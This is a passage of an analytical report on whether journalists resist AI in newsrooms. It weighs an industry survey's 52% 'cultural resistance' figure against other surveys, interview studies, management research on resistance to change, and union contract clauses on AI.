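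The Italian site Il Corriere del Giorno similarly altered the study's finding on training. Lambertini and colleagues reported that 61% of newsrooms had no formal programme for developing new skills, such as short-form video and AI. The site reported that these newsrooms offer no training in AI. Since 61% is also the share of leaders who cited a lack of skills, a reader could easily mistake the two results for one.

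Most of these errors make newsrooms look more hostile to AI, or further behind, than the study found. There is no sign that anyone intended this. A conflict between journalists and machines is easier to write about than the results of a multiple-choice question with few respondents, and the mistakes that went uncorrected were ones that fit that story.

### What the makers stood to gain

FT Strategies runs the AI Lab, a 23-week programme supported by the Google News Initiative. The programme begins with an audit of a publisher's readiness for AI and provides a "change management framework", which consultants typically offer to organisations whose staff are reluctant to change. Google, which funds the initiative, also sells AI. FT Strategies' article on the industry's reaction to the study ends by inviting readers to get in touch about its services.

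This justifies reading the study carefully, but it is weak evidence that the makers inflated the 52%. They had little to gain from doing so, because the AI Lab also helps publishers who lack skills or don't know what to use AI for. Any order of the top three barriers would have served the firm about equally well. If it had wanted resistance to come first, it could have offered fewer options or played down the result for skills. Instead it put the skills figure, which was higher, first in its executive summary.

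Lambertini and colleagues also made the figure easy to check by printing the question and the base with the chart. When they found mislabelled data after the report had gone to print, they corrected three charts and said so, even where a figure changed by only one percentage point. None of the corrections affects the chart of barriers. The report still contains some slips. For example, the share of leaders who saw skills or talent gaps as a limit on their goals is 38% in one chapter and 40% in the appendix. But this looks like ordinary carelessness, and many commercial surveys disclose much less.

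The makers' interests more plausibly influenced the question itself. It asks what is "preventing" wider adoption, which presumes that newsrooms should be adopting AI more widely. A publisher that had considered AI for a task and decided against it had no suitable answer. The makers' interests may also explain why there was no option about the quality of the tools. A consultancy that helps clients adopt AI, working with a sponsor that sells it, would naturally look for obstacles inside the client's organisation. This could have affected the result without the makers intending it.

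The 52% figure can support a modest claim about what some newsroom leaders perceive, but not a claim about how journalists in general behave. The researchers counted answers to this question from 216 people, mostly newsroom leaders, who volunteered for the survey in spring 2026. Of these, 52% named "cultural resistance or scepticism" as one of the barriers to wider use of AI in their newsroom, compared with 61% who named a lack of skills or expertise.

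## What surveys of journalists and other executives show

Several research teams and companies have surveyed journalists about AI. Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025) ran the most careful of these surveys, which 1,004 UK journalists answered between late August and early November 2024. The Reuters Institute published the results in November 2025 as *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms*.

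### How often British journalists use AI

The researchers started with 40,040 names from a commercial database of journalists. They picked 18,263 at random and sent each up to ten invitations. Only people they invited could take part. They checked that each respondent worked for a news outlet with a British audience, and that journalism provided at least half the person's income or took up at least 18 hours of their week.

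At least 5.5% of the people invited are in the sample. With so few replies, people who find AI exciting or alarming may be over-represented. The sample is also older and more male than the journalists counted in the census, and Thurman and colleagues suspect that men's greater interest in AI is partly responsible. Even so, random invitations are a much better basis for describing a profession than an open call. The survey also reached the rank-and-file journalists whom the Future Newsrooms Study largely missed, as 39% of respondents had only "limited editorial responsibility".

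Just over half of respondents (56%) used AI for at least one journalistic task every week, 27% used it less often, and 16% had never used it. They gave these answers after seeing a list of 31 tasks. When the researchers had asked earlier in the questionnaire how often people worked with AI, without showing the list, only 34% said at least weekly and 36% said never.

The authors think the list jogged people's memories. Their definition of AI was also broad, running from rule-based automation to machine learning. The most common daily use was grammar checking and copy-editing, at 14%, and some of the people who first said "never" had presumably been using grammar checkers for years. A reporter could sincerely tell an editor that they don't use AI and still count as a user in this survey.

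Respondents used AI mostly for language tasks. At least once a month, 49% used it to transcribe or caption, 33% to translate and 30% to check grammar or edit copy. Fewer used it for work closer to the story itself, such as research (22%), headlines and other parts of an article (16%), checking facts or sources (12%) and first drafts (10%). Journalists who produced photographs tended to use AI less than others. Of journalists who worked in five or more formats, such as text, audio and video, 62% used AI at least monthly, compared with 48% of those who worked in only one.

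Some journalists may hide this use from colleagues. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks journalists said they used AI for themselves, but eighth among the uses they had seen elsewhere in their outlet. Thurman and colleagues suggest that some journalists may not feel comfortable admitting that they use AI for research. If so, editors who judge by what staff say in meetings will overestimate their reluctance to use AI.

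### Threat and opportunity

Of the British respondents, 62% saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, and 15% saw it as a large or very large opportunity. Respondents could give both answers, but only 5% did. Another 29% saw neither a large threat nor a large opportunity, which people tend to leave out when they quote the 62%.

The question was about "AI" and "journalism" and didn't mention the tools in the respondent's own newsroom. A journalist might have been thinking of fabricated videos, or of chatbots that answer readers' questions and so keep them from visiting the newspaper's site. Publishers also worry about losing those visits, and Meier began an article on the Future Newsrooms Study with the effect of AI search tools on publishers' traffic. Someone could see these as grave threats and still have no objection to automatic transcripts.

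The researchers then listed seven possible ethical consequences of using AI in journalism. Most respondents were "extremely concerned" about damage to public trust (60%), accuracy (57%) and originality (54%). Fewer were extremely concerned about journalism that isn't open about how it was made (45%), unbalanced content (44%), accidental plagiarism (35%) and the exposure of personal data (25%). The list covered harms to the work or to the public but not job losses, so the survey can't show whether journalists worry more about those harms or about their own livelihoods.

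Attitudes varied a good deal with seniority:

| Level of responsibility | Number of people | Use AI daily | Never use AI | Large opportunity | Large threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited editorial responsibility | 371 | 6% | 39% | 10% | 67% |
| Authority over a division or department | 421 | 12% | 35% | 14% | 60% |
| Strategic authority over the organisation | 157 | 18% | 24% | 34% | 53% |

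The figures for use come from the simpler question, which did not list tasks. People with strategic authority were three times as likely as the rank and file to use AI every day, and more than three times as likely to see a large opportunity in it. The top group had only 157 people, but these gaps are still too wide to be due to chance.

Thurman and colleagues offer several explanations. Some senior staff have the job of promoting AI, while ordinary journalists worry about how it affects the meaning of their work. Senior staff may also face fewer restrictions, because much of what they do with AI never reaches the public. The BBC's guidelines, for example, are less restrictive about using AI to give staff information or analysis than about using it to create material for publication. A managing editor runs little risk in having a chatbot summarise the quarterly audience figures, but a reporter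 who uses one to summarise a court judgment may have to publish a correction.

Most respondents to the Future Newsrooms Study held senior jobs like those in the bottom row of the table. If they resemble their British counterparts, they use AI more than their staff do and expect more benefit from it. They might then see what a reporter considers normal caution as an obstacle. But more of the senior group in the table saw AI as a large threat than as a large opportunity, and levels of ethical concern differed by no more than five percentage points on average between the ranks.

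Age explains much less of the resistance to AI than rank does. Journalists under 30 were more likely to use AI weekly than those aged 50 and over (42% against 29%), but the two groups were about equally likely to see it as a large threat. Resistance therefore probably won't disappear as older staff retire.

Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the worry either. The researchers asked respondents six true-or-false questions about AI, such as whether machine-learning algorithms learn from data. Those who got at least five right were more likely to see a large opportunity than those who got fewer than three right (24% against 7%), but about as likely to see a large threat. They were also somewhat more concerned about the seven ethical consequences. On average, 74% were strongly or extremely concerned about each one, compared with 67% of those who got fewer than three right.

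This is some evidence against the theory that resistance is a "framing problem", since the people who understood the technology best were still worried. But the quiz tested general knowledge of machine learning, and a journalist may know that data can be biased without knowing how well the office transcription tool handles a Glasgow accent.

Whether people used AI made a bigger difference:

| Use of AI for journalism | Large opportunity | Large threat | Strongly or extremely concerned (average of seven consequences) |
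|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 68% | 75% |
| Less than weekly | 9% | 64% | 73% |
| Weekly | 25% | 54% | 71% |
| Daily | 45% | 48% | 58% |

The authors say this "highlights the importance of technology use for shaping attitudes". Journalists may warm to AI as they get used to it, but the finding would fit equally well if people who already liked the idea of AI took it up and people who disliked it stayed away. An employer who made everyone use AI daily in the hope of improving their attitudes would be assuming that use changes attitudes. Even among daily users, about a tenth of the sample, 74% were strongly or extremely concerned about public trust.

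Journalists who avoid AI may also be following their employer's lead. Among those with one main outlet who could describe its position, 39% said it supported AI, 42% said it was neutral and 20% said it was opposed. About a third of respondents said their outlet provided AI training, but this was 50% at outlets owned by conglomerates and 14% at independent ones. In *With reservations the spread of AI in UK journalism*, a summary by LMU, the Munich university where Thurman teaches, Thäsler-Kordonouri expects poorer outlets to keep using AI less unless something changes substantially. Low use at a small magazine may therefore be due to a lack of money, regardless of what its staff think of AI.

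### The chores that remain

Among the British respondents, those who used AI most were the most likely to say they worked on low-level tasks, such as transcribing and cleaning data, too often. The figure was 59% among daily users and 37% among those who never used it. Advocates of AI in newsrooms often promise that it will take over this kind of work and leave journalists more time for interviews and investigations.

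Respondents who never used AI were the most content with the time they had for complex and creative work. Among them, 66% said they did about the right amount, compared with 55% of daily users.

AI may create drudgery, since somebody has to write the prompts, clean up the data and check the results. But Thurman and colleagues point out that the connection could run the other way, because journalists with the most low-level tasks have the most reason to try AI. Suppose a reporter used to spend ten hours a week typing up interviews and now spends four hours correcting AI transcripts. The tool has saved six hours, but if the reporter still thinks four is too many, they would appear in the survey as a frequent AI user with too much dull work. A columnist who rarely interviews anyone would report neither.

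The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities without a record of what people's work was like before they started using AI. The researchers would need to question the same journalists again after some months or, better, give a tool to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves. The survey does show that, by late 2024, the journalists who used AI most still had tedious tasks to do.

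### What has changed since 2024

The British fieldwork is now two years old, and AI tools have improved greatly since then. Newer surveys suggest that AI use has continued to spread, though most of them used weaker methods.

Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026) is based on a January and February survey of 1,899 people in 19 markets. In the past year, 48% had used generative AI to brainstorm ideas such as angles or headlines, 43% for research or fact-checking, and 41% to transcribe or summarise interviews. 21% said they didn't use it at all, down from 33% a year earlier, as Radio Ink (2026) reported.

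Part of that drop could come from a change in who replied. More than a third of respondents in North America avoided generative AI, compared with 30% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 11% in Asia-Pacific. For the overall figure to be 21%, about half of the respondents must have been from Asia-Pacific, unless Cision weighted its results. If a smaller share of the previous year's respondents came from that region, non-use would have fallen even if nobody had changed their habits. But non-use also fell within North America, from 49% a year before, so at least some of the change is probably real. Cision revised several questions for 2026 and warns that comparisons with earlier years may not be possible.

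*Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026), written for Cision in Press Gazette, discusses a survey in which 27% of respondents had used generative AI for "content creation", which might mean social media posts or articles. Abramo therefore takes a little too much comfort from the finding that "the story itself remains firmly in human hands".

Muck Rack (2026) analysed answers from 897 journalists, most of them American, collected between 30 January and 2 March. It found that 82% used at least one AI tool, up from 77% the year before. ChatGPT was the most popular, at 47%, followed by transcription tools at 40%. According to the report's wording in Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade* (2026), the 82% covers everyone who didn't choose "none of the listed tools", so it includes reporters who used AI only to transcribe interviews.

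In Muck Rack's survey, 18% of journalists did not use AI, about half of Cision's figure for North America, although both companies ran their surveys in the same winter. Muck Rack asked about a list of tools, while Cision asked what people had used generative AI for, and the two surveys reached different people. The share of American journalists who use AI is evidently hard to estimate to within about 15 points, but both companies found that it was rising.

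Cision and Muck Rack sell services to public relations departments and find respondents through their own networks. Cision emailed the people in its media database and also shared the survey through PR Newswire for Journalists. Thousands of journalists use Muck Rack's free tools, so they are an obvious group for it to survey. Reporters who never answer emails from PR companies, a large part of the profession, are probably missing. The firms' main commercial interest is in press releases and pitches, so their AI figures are less suspect than Cision's finding that 66% of journalists rely on material from PR people for story ideas.

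Worries about AI look smaller in these surveys, mainly because the companies asked about them differently. In Muck Rack's survey, 26% named "unchecked AI" as a top concern for the industry, up from 18%, while disinformation and lack of funding were each named by 32%. That question measured how AI ranked against other concerns, whereas the British survey asked how big a threat AI was on its own. A journalist who sees AI as a serious threat but worries more about funding would count in the British 62% but not in the American 26%. In Cision's survey, 43% chose "navigating the rise and impact of AI" as one of the biggest challenges of the past year, which could include learning to use it.

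### Switzerland, Germany, Austria and Australia

Fürst and colleagues (2025) surveyed 730 media professionals across Switzerland's three main language regions. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Clear Majority of Swiss Media Professionals Use AI Tools*, 87% use AI, including 18% who rarely do. The other 13% never use it, close to the British figure of 16%. While 63% considered AI useful for their work, 70% feared it could undermine public trust in the media.

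About a third of the Swiss respondents believed that AI had improved the quality of their reporting, while 38% had seen little or no improvement. 18% said they didn't have enough time to check AI-generated information carefully, and 15% said that AI had led to errors in their newsroom. A majority said that their editorial team had no systematic quality checks for AI, or none that they knew of, which gives journalists in those newsrooms a fairly good reason to refuse to use it for anything factual.

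In spring 2026, while FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA were surveying leaders, the Austrian market research company Marketagent asked 579 journalists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland whether they agreed with a series of statements about AI. In its *Journalist\*innenbarometer* (2026), 72% agreed that AI undermines the credibility of journalism in the long run. Agreement was highest in Germany (76%) and lowest in Switzerland (65%). Agreeing with a supplied statement takes less conviction than raising a worry unprompted, and only 31% agreed "completely". More than half (56%) also agreed that AI makes journalistic standards and media brands more important, so apparently many of the journalists expect AI both to damage journalism's reputation and to make good journalism more valuable.

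Australian journalists were slower to take up generative AI but are catching up. According to Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* (2026), 54% of 803 journalists surveyed in January 2026 used generative AI in their work, up from 37% in 2024. Over the same period, the share concerned about its effect on the integrity or quality of journalism rose from 88% to 93%. Medianet, like Cision and Muck Rack, serves the PR industry.

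Medianet also found that 22% of its respondents had lost work to generative AI in 2025 or knew someone who had, up from 12% in 2023. This figure can overstate how many journalists lost work themselves, because if a radio station replaces one presenter, dozens of former colleagues can say they know someone affected. It is a better measure of how many have seen AI take work from someone they know, which may be what matters for understanding resistance. A training session on prompts is unlikely to reassure a freelancer whose friend has lost a regular column to a chatbot.

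Worry has grown alongside use in Australia and in Muck Rack's survey. Amrita Sidhu, Medianet's managing director, calls the Australian trend "a pragmatic but painful adoption". If using AI generally calmed journalists, one would expect worry to fall as use rose. Perhaps the new users did become calmer while everyone else grew more alarmed, or perhaps many took up the tools without much liking them because they had too much to do. In Cision's survey, 49% of respondents cited pressures such as shrinking budgets, staff cuts and heavier workloads, up from 29% the year before, according to Radio Ink.

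Journalists are also stricter about other people's use of AI than about their own. Abramo reports that 53% of journalists in Cision's survey opposed receiving pitches or press releases written by AI, while 21% were in favour. In Australia, 78% of the journalists who used AI themselves said that an AI-generated pitch made them trust PR material less. This may be somewhat hypocritical, but the two uses differ. A reporter can discard a chatbot's bad headline ideas, but has to check whether an AI-written press release is true.

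### What executives say they have gained

Executives tend to report efficiency gains from AI much more often than revenue gains. Eeman and Gupta (2025), in *Where publishers are seeing AI’s real value*, surveyed more than 100 media leaders for WAN-IFRA in the second quarter of 2025, with support from the publishing-software company Stibo DX. According to All About Newspapers' *WAN-IFRA’s 6th AI report reveals publishers’ perspective on value equation*, three-quarters reported efficiency improvements, 64% better content production, 55% faster publishing and 44% a better allocation of resources. Only 9% reported direct revenue gains.

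These figures are leaders' impressions, and 9% of a sample of about 100 is only around nine people, but the gap between 75% and 9% is still very large. Eeman argues that revenue is "often the wrong metric" for AI in media, because lower costs, higher speed and better quality come sooner and are easier to measure. Less than a year later, the Future Newsrooms Study, also from WAN-IFRA, criticised publishers for judging AI mainly by the time it saves.

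In May 2025, *Survey finds gaps between expectations of publishers and current results* (Anderson, 2025) reported on another survey of publishers, in which 91% found it difficult or very difficult to measure the value of using AI. While 73% considered cost savings important, only 19% were finding AI helpful with them. Similarly, 60% considered revenue important, but only 13% were finding AI helpful with it. Yet 57% said that the investment justified the cost, so some of them must have reached that view despite finding the value of AI hard to measure.

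Efficiency gains for a publisher also don't necessarily benefit its journalists. The ten case studies that Eeman and Gupta chose include the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong, which saves more than 300 hours a month by using AI for summaries, editing and translation, according to All About Newspapers. That is about as much work as two full-time employees do, and the newspaper could either use the time for reporting or cut the jobs. AsiaOne, a news site in Singapore, used an AI model to target advertisements better, which raised revenue by 20% and allowed it to cut its sales staff by 40%. A reporter there could reasonably worry about newsroom cuts too.

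### Users who fear it

Resisting a tool usually means refusing to use it. By that measure, only a minority resisted AI in each of these surveys, although in Australia that minority was 46%. Some non-users have no strong objection to AI. In the British survey, about a third of those who said they never used it did not see it as a large threat to journalism.

By a rough estimate, 24% of British respondents said they never used AI and saw it as a large threat. This group is the survey's closest measure of resisters. About 17% used AI at least weekly and also saw it as a large threat. These estimates use the simpler question about AI use. The list of tasks showed that many apparent non-users did use AI, so estimates based on it would probably make the first group smaller and the second larger.

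The second group is hard to classify as resistant. Its members use AI, but they might still speak against it in a staff meeting or refuse to let it draft their articles. An editor would be more likely to notice their complaints than the transcripts they make with AI.

These journalists accept AI for some tasks but object to using it for others, or to how they expect their employer or people online to use it. Describing them as "resistant" is therefore wrong unless we say what they resist. Encouraging them to use AI more would not address their objections.

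## Reasons journalists give in interviews

Surveys can measure how many journalists avoid or fear AI, but respondents usually have to choose from prewritten answers. In interviews, journalists can explain their objections in their own words, and researchers can ask what they mean. For example, a reporter who would tick "concerned about accuracy" on a survey may object specifically to having to approve forty machine-written summaries in a morning.

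Interviews can't show how common a reason is among journalists. Researchers who study AI in newsrooms this way typically speak to one or two dozen people, whom they choose for variety or because they can reach them. In *AI and Well-being among Danish Journalists*, Holsbo, Thomsen and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this limit by adding a survey. They interviewed managers and staff at eight Danish media companies, as well as 12 freelancers, and then sent a questionnaire to members of the journalists' union. Only 85 of the union's 18,000 members completed it, and the researchers warn against treating the results as representative.

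### Using AI with reservations

Few of the journalists in these interviews reject AI altogether. For *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dodds, Yeung and colleagues interviewed 13 people from Dutch newspapers, broadcasters and other media organisations between May and August 2023. ChatGPT was less than a year old, so the answers record early reactions. The newsrooms were trying out tools and drafting rules, which one editor called a "living document". In one newsroom, journalists and editors sent the IT department a wish list of what AI should do for them. A data editor would have been happy for AI to test alternative headlines on 30 articles, compared with the 15 that staff managed by hand.

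Dodds and colleagues call this "controlled change". They argue that journalists set the terms on which AI enters their work, rather than passively accepting it or resisting it wholesale. However, the phrase comes from an editor-in-chief, and the interviewees also included strategy directors and innovation managers, whose jobs allow them to set terms. Reporters without that authority may have felt less in control.

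Journalists in Bangladesh described using AI as close to a necessity. Murtuza and Oliullah (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption Among Bangladeshi Journalists*, interviewed 23 reporters, copy editors, senior editors and digital staff between May and September 2025. The interviewees used ChatGPT and similar tools for research, translation, headlines and drafts, and believed that almost all their colleagues in the country did too. A senior reporter at an online outlet gave this reason for keeping up with AI: "we need it to survive". Only one interviewee, at a national daily, said that their employer required AI use and provided training. The rest had mostly learned from friends and colleagues or taught themselves. These accounts fit poorly with a standard theory of technology adoption, which predicts that people take up a tool more readily when their organisation supports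 them.

These journalists worried about errors, lost creativity and unemployment, much as journalists elsewhere do. Murtuza and Oliullah conclude that these worries did little to hinder adoption. Their sample can't quite establish that, because they recruited people through one researcher's personal connections and could easily have missed journalists who had given up on the tools. But the interviews do show that someone can use AI regularly out of fear of falling behind, which a manager who measured acceptance by log-ins would miss.

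### Principle, authorship and accountability

Some journalists refuse a particular use of AI however well it works. One contributor to the Columbia Journalism Review's *How We're Using AI* finds that AI helps with productivity but won't let it write, even though writing is their least favourite task. They won't use it even for formulaic stories about company earnings, because they believe readers deserve to hear the news from a person who understands why they need it. Better software wouldn't answer this objection, and neither would training, since the journalist already finds AI useful. An employer could let such people opt out of AI drafting, or require it and accept that some will leave.

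Other journalists might accept more help from AI if it were clear who is responsible for the result. A Dutch technology journalist told Dodds and colleagues that asking a model to summarise a 30-page document meant handing over the journalist's own work. "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents," the journalist said. A journalist who has read only the summary can't properly vouch for an article based on it.

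In *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) report similar concerns at an independent local newsroom in continental Europe. They interviewed ten people there for about an hour each, including the director and the social media manager. Several wanted to know what they must not do with AI as journalists, and what would happen when something went wrong.

Newsrooms usually say that a person will check everything AI produces. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), former BBC executive Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Sharma describes three approaches to governing AI. In some newsrooms, journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without a formal policy, as most of the Bangladeshi interviewees did. Others have written guidelines and set up committees, and a few large organisations, including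 the BBC, employ specialists in responsible AI. Almost all of them still rely on human oversight as their main safeguard, and it is under strain. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said the burden fell on overworked middle managers. At Scroll, an Indian news site, checking AI-assisted material exhausted staff, so the company limited how much they are expected to review.

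The matter has become more pressing in Europe since August 2026, when EU rules began requiring publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, the responsible-AI officer at Czech Television, doubts that the exception will work well in practice, because it is very easy not to open the sources an AI tool cites.

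Journalists with this concern need both a rule on who is responsible for what and enough time to do the checking, because without that time the rule would mainly determine who gets blamed.

Executives can feel just as strongly about authorship. Ole Reissmann, the director of AI at Der Spiegel, objects to outside AI systems that take apart the magazine's journalism, reassemble it and put the magazine's name on the result. "We scream," Reissmann told Sharma. A reporter who doesn't want their byline on a machine's draft has much the same complaint, though few people would attribute Reissmann's to cultural resistance to AI.

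### Doubts about the tools

Many objections concern the quality of the output. A journalist at one of the Danish companies found AI-generated text full of clichés and below the standard the employer expected. In Bangladesh, a special correspondent noticed that a tool called Donald Trump the former president in text about a bill from his current term. A copy editor there said that the tools couldn't keep up with changes in Bangla.

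These journalists had tried the tools, and their complaints are specific enough to test. An editor could compare a tool's output with the staff's own work on the newsroom's usual material, then drop the uses where the tool does badly. The editor would need to repeat the comparison as the tools improve. General accuracy tests help somewhat, but they may not cover the newsroom's language or subjects. A demonstration is a good way to answer an outdated objection, but if it confirms the objection, the newsroom needs a better tool.

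Sorrentino and colleagues argue that their ten interviewees judged AI less by its performance than by whether they would understand the tools, have a say in their use and remain able to answer for the work. The researchers call the difference between being formally included and having real influence a "perception gap". But they asked about participation in newsroom policy, training and talks with AI suppliers, and the answers fell under the same three headings. The same journalists might have said more about clichés if the questions had been different.

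### Professional identity

Some researchers look for an explanation in how journalists see themselves. *Reinforce, readjust, reclaim* (Møller, Skovsgaard and de Vreese, 2024) sets out the theory that journalists base their claim to expertise partly on their central place in producing the news, and that AI challenges that place.

A companion study, *A Little of that Human Touch* (Møller, van Dalen and Skovsgaard, 2025), examined what ordinary Danish journalists thought of AI. Most accepted that it could streamline news production. They feared for public trust and jobs across the profession, but their more immediate worry was that their own work would become less meaningful. They responded by emphasising judgement, empathy and creativity, which they considered beyond AI. These were reactions to early generative AI, and journalists who define their role by what AI can't do may have to keep redefining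 it as the technology improves.

Holsbo and colleagues describe a case in which AI lowered journalists' standing without taking their jobs. At one company, the most experienced journalists had served as the "collective memory", and colleagues asked them about old stories. Then AI made the archive easy to search. A course in prompting wouldn't restore their standing, but an editor might ask them to check the search results, since they would know what was missing.

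Identity can also help explain why journalists welcome some uses of AI. People at nearly all eight Danish companies were glad to hand over transcription, which is presumably not why most of them became journalists. Møller, Cools and Skovsgaard surveyed 299 Danish journalists for *One Size Fits Some* and found that their ideas about what a journalist is for shape how they take up generative AI.

However, an editor who blames every complaint on wounded professional pride has an excuse to ignore complaints about errors. What sounds like pride may also be a worry about skills. A newspaper journalist in Bangladesh said that creative thoughts no longer came "because the brain is becoming lazy". Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, has also noticed that many young people in the newsroom want to do everything quickly with AI and are "not thinking a lot". Shehu is considering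 AI-detection software to discourage overreliance.

### Orders, targets and jobs

The way an employer introduces AI can cause objections that the tool itself would not. Managers at one Danish company required everyone to use AI for at least one task a day and told the interviewers that "opting out is not an option". Some journalists at companies that required AI use felt pressured and resistant, and one had to make an effort to remember to use it. People reported better experiences where use was voluntary.

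Holsbo and colleagues conclude that staff resist AI more when managers order them to use it, and accept it more readily when managers involve them. Eight companies are too few to settle this, and managers may have given orders because their staff were already reluctant. But the interviewees' accounts support the conclusion. A daily quota also seems an odd way to introduce a labour-saving tool, because a reporter who saves an hour with it has a reason to use it without being told. The obvious remedy is to drop the quota and let staff choose which tasks to use the tool for.

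Concerns about production targets are harder to address. Management at one company expected AI to raise the number of articles required from nine to 18 a week. Managers elsewhere said they would use the time saved to produce better journalism. Most journalists said AI had not yet changed their workload much, but many feared higher targets would follow. To reassure them, an employer would have to make a commitment about output targets, preferably in figures.

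Journalists who fear for their jobs need a commitment on staffing, which some unions have tried to write into contracts. The Danish interviews suggest that this fear is often about more than AI. One journalist counted 12 to 15 rounds of layoffs in 15 years, and most of those interviewed agreed with their managers that the industry's finances were a bigger threat than the technology. Some roles were more exposed than others. Managers at one company acknowledged that captioning and layout jobs might disappear. Another company planned to keep its journalists but possibly employ fewer student assistants, whom a commitment covering only journalists would not protect.

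### No time to learn

Interviewees also said they lacked time to learn, as FT Strategies had found in its employee survey. "I'm already stretched thin, I never disconnect, I'm always on call," one told Sorrentino and colleagues, after saying that they would like to take AI courses. Danish journalists had a similar problem with their employer's voluntary webinars. These journalists need training during working hours and someone to cover their other work. More enthusiasm from management would not help and might annoy them.

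Lack of time also limits how much journalists want to be involved in decisions about AI. Eight of Sorrentino and colleagues' ten interviewees said they would take part only on certain conditions. One thought that giving feedback to technology companies was extra work and should count as working time. Another was interested in the discussions but didn't want to become a coordinator because they had been hired as a journalist. Field reporters cared more about having clear guidelines than about helping to write them.

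Sorrentino and colleagues propose a framework called Gradual Voluntary Participation to accommodate these differences. Journalists can choose where to take part on a grid with two axes. One axis is the depth of involvement, from helping to define policy, through shaping how people work and designing tools, to building and maintaining shared systems. The other is its scope, from a single newsroom, through groups of newsrooms and the whole industry, to the public. A reporter could work closely on one tool in their own newsroom and ignore industry policy, or do the opposite, and neither choice would rank below the other.

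The grid comes with five principles. Employers should recognise participation without forcing it, regularly revisit the values behind their AI use, and teach people what they need when they need it. Journalists should be able to overrule the AI, and records should show who decided what.

The framework allows for people declining, which many plans for involving staff overlook. Its weakness is that it would itself take time. Its recommendations include certificates, regular collection of staff's values, and logs of when journalists depart from an AI suggestion. Reporters who are always on call seem unlikely to welcome the logs. Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge that newsrooms with few resources may struggle to keep this up, and that the framework cannot be enforced if managers ignore what was agreed. They illustrate it with a hypothetical newsroom and have not yet tried it in a real one.

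### The argument over the word "resistance"

Management writers have argued for decades about "resistance to change". The traditional view assumes that the change is reasonable and that employees who oppose it are an obstacle for managers to remove. This view has some merit, because a publisher that is losing money can't wait until everyone agrees, and some objections are self-interested or based on a misunderstanding.

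Ford, Ford and D'Amelio (2008) argue that blaming resistance on irrational employees is one-sided and favours the people promoting the change. They say that managers help to cause resistance through what they do and fail to do, and that resistance can be a resource. In *Decoding Resistance to Change*, Ford and Ford (2009) warn that managers who feel threatened by resistance may become defensive or stop communicating, and that some are so anxious to be right that they lose sight of their goals.

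One of the Danish companies let journalists try new AI functions in a test environment and comment on them before they became part of normal work. According to Holsbo and colleagues, this helped turn initial resistance into suggestions for improvement. The functions would probably have been worse if managers had dismissed the complaints.

Piderit (2000), in *Rethinking Resistance and Recognizing Ambivalence*, objects to the word "resistance" for a different reason, arguing that sorting employees into supporters and resisters loses information because people's attitudes to a change have several dimensions and often conflict. The Columbia Journalism Review contributor who values AI but won't write with it has conflicting attitudes of this kind, as do the Bangladeshi journalists who depend on tools they distrust.

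Critics of management go further than Ford and colleagues, pointing out that managers who treat resistance as a resource usually still want the change to succeed, and listen to objections for that purpose. This leaves little room for an objection that ought to stop the change. If the copy editor is right about Bangla, the best response may be to stop using the tool for Bangla.

*Revisiting resistance to change and how to manage it* (Warrick, 2025) quotes Lawrence, who wrote in 1969 that resistance "may be soundly based or not" but is always a sign that management should look into it further. An editor who follows this advice doesn't have to decide in advance who is right.

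Lambertini and colleagues draw on both sides of the argument when they call cultural resistance "a framing problem". Like Ford and colleagues, they partly blame leaders, but they also treat the objections as something to get rid of. In their closing advice, however, they want journalists to "influence tools and workflows rather than passively receive them". Journalists with that influence could change the plan as well as hear a better explanation of it.

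The interviews support the framing theory in one respect: when Danish managers said little about their long-term plans for AI, staff speculated about job cuts. Clearer information would have helped, at least if the plans were harmless. But better framing would not have reduced the workload at the company that expected 18 articles a week instead of nine. It also can't give overworked reporters more time or settle who is responsible for an AI tool's mistakes. Addressing most of the reasons in these interviews would require changes to workload, rules or tools. Interviews can't show whether the same is true of most journalists' reasons.

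Interviews may also make objections look more considered than they are. According to *Uses of Generative AI in the Newsroom* (2024), journalists' reasons for using or not using generative AI rested on intuition and gut feeling. Someone who simply dislikes AI might give a researcher an ethical argument because it sounds better, and presenting the technology differently could then do a lot to change that person's view. But journalists also relied on gut feeling when they decided to use AI, so it discredits the sceptics no more than the enthusiasts. To understand a particular refusal, an editor could ask what would change the person's mind. If a reporter asks for fewer errors, or for two hours a week to practise, management can act on that.

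## Strikes, grievances and contract clauses over AI

In contract negotiations, journalists must put their demands on AI in writing, and the employer must accept, amend or refuse them. The resulting documents are more specific than a survey answer about threats, and they also show what managers are unwilling to promise.

Most of the recent disputes took place in the United States, where the NewsGuild represents more journalists than any other union. In February 2026, 57 of its 283 contracts with news organisations, or one in five, contained language on AI, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP. The first of these contracts date from 2023. The number has probably risen since then. Staff at the Philadelphia Inquirer approved a contract with AI rules in the autumn (Editor and Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*), and a November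 agreement covering nearly 200 newspaper workers in Maine also includes AI protections (Phillips, 2026, *News Guild of Maine Ratifies Historic, Expanded Contract*).

### What the clauses require

Many news companies have published their own rules on AI, but they can change them at any time. A collective agreement usually binds the company for several years. A union that thinks the company has broken the agreement can file a grievance, a formal complaint that may go to an outside arbitrator. Unions had an early reason to want this protection. Poynter (2023), the American journalism institute, reported that at least one publisher had already broken a pledge not to replace workers with AI, and cited layoffs of a four-person team at G/O Media.

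The usual clauses cover the following:

| Clause | What the employer must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Have a person check AI-generated material before publication | How thorough the check is and how much time staff get for it |
| Disclosure | Tell readers when it has used AI | Which uses count and what the label says |
| Notice and bargaining | Warn the union before introducing a tool and negotiate over its effects | Whether the union can stop the tool |
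| Byline control | Leave journalists' names off AI-produced work if they object | Whether the work appears anyway |
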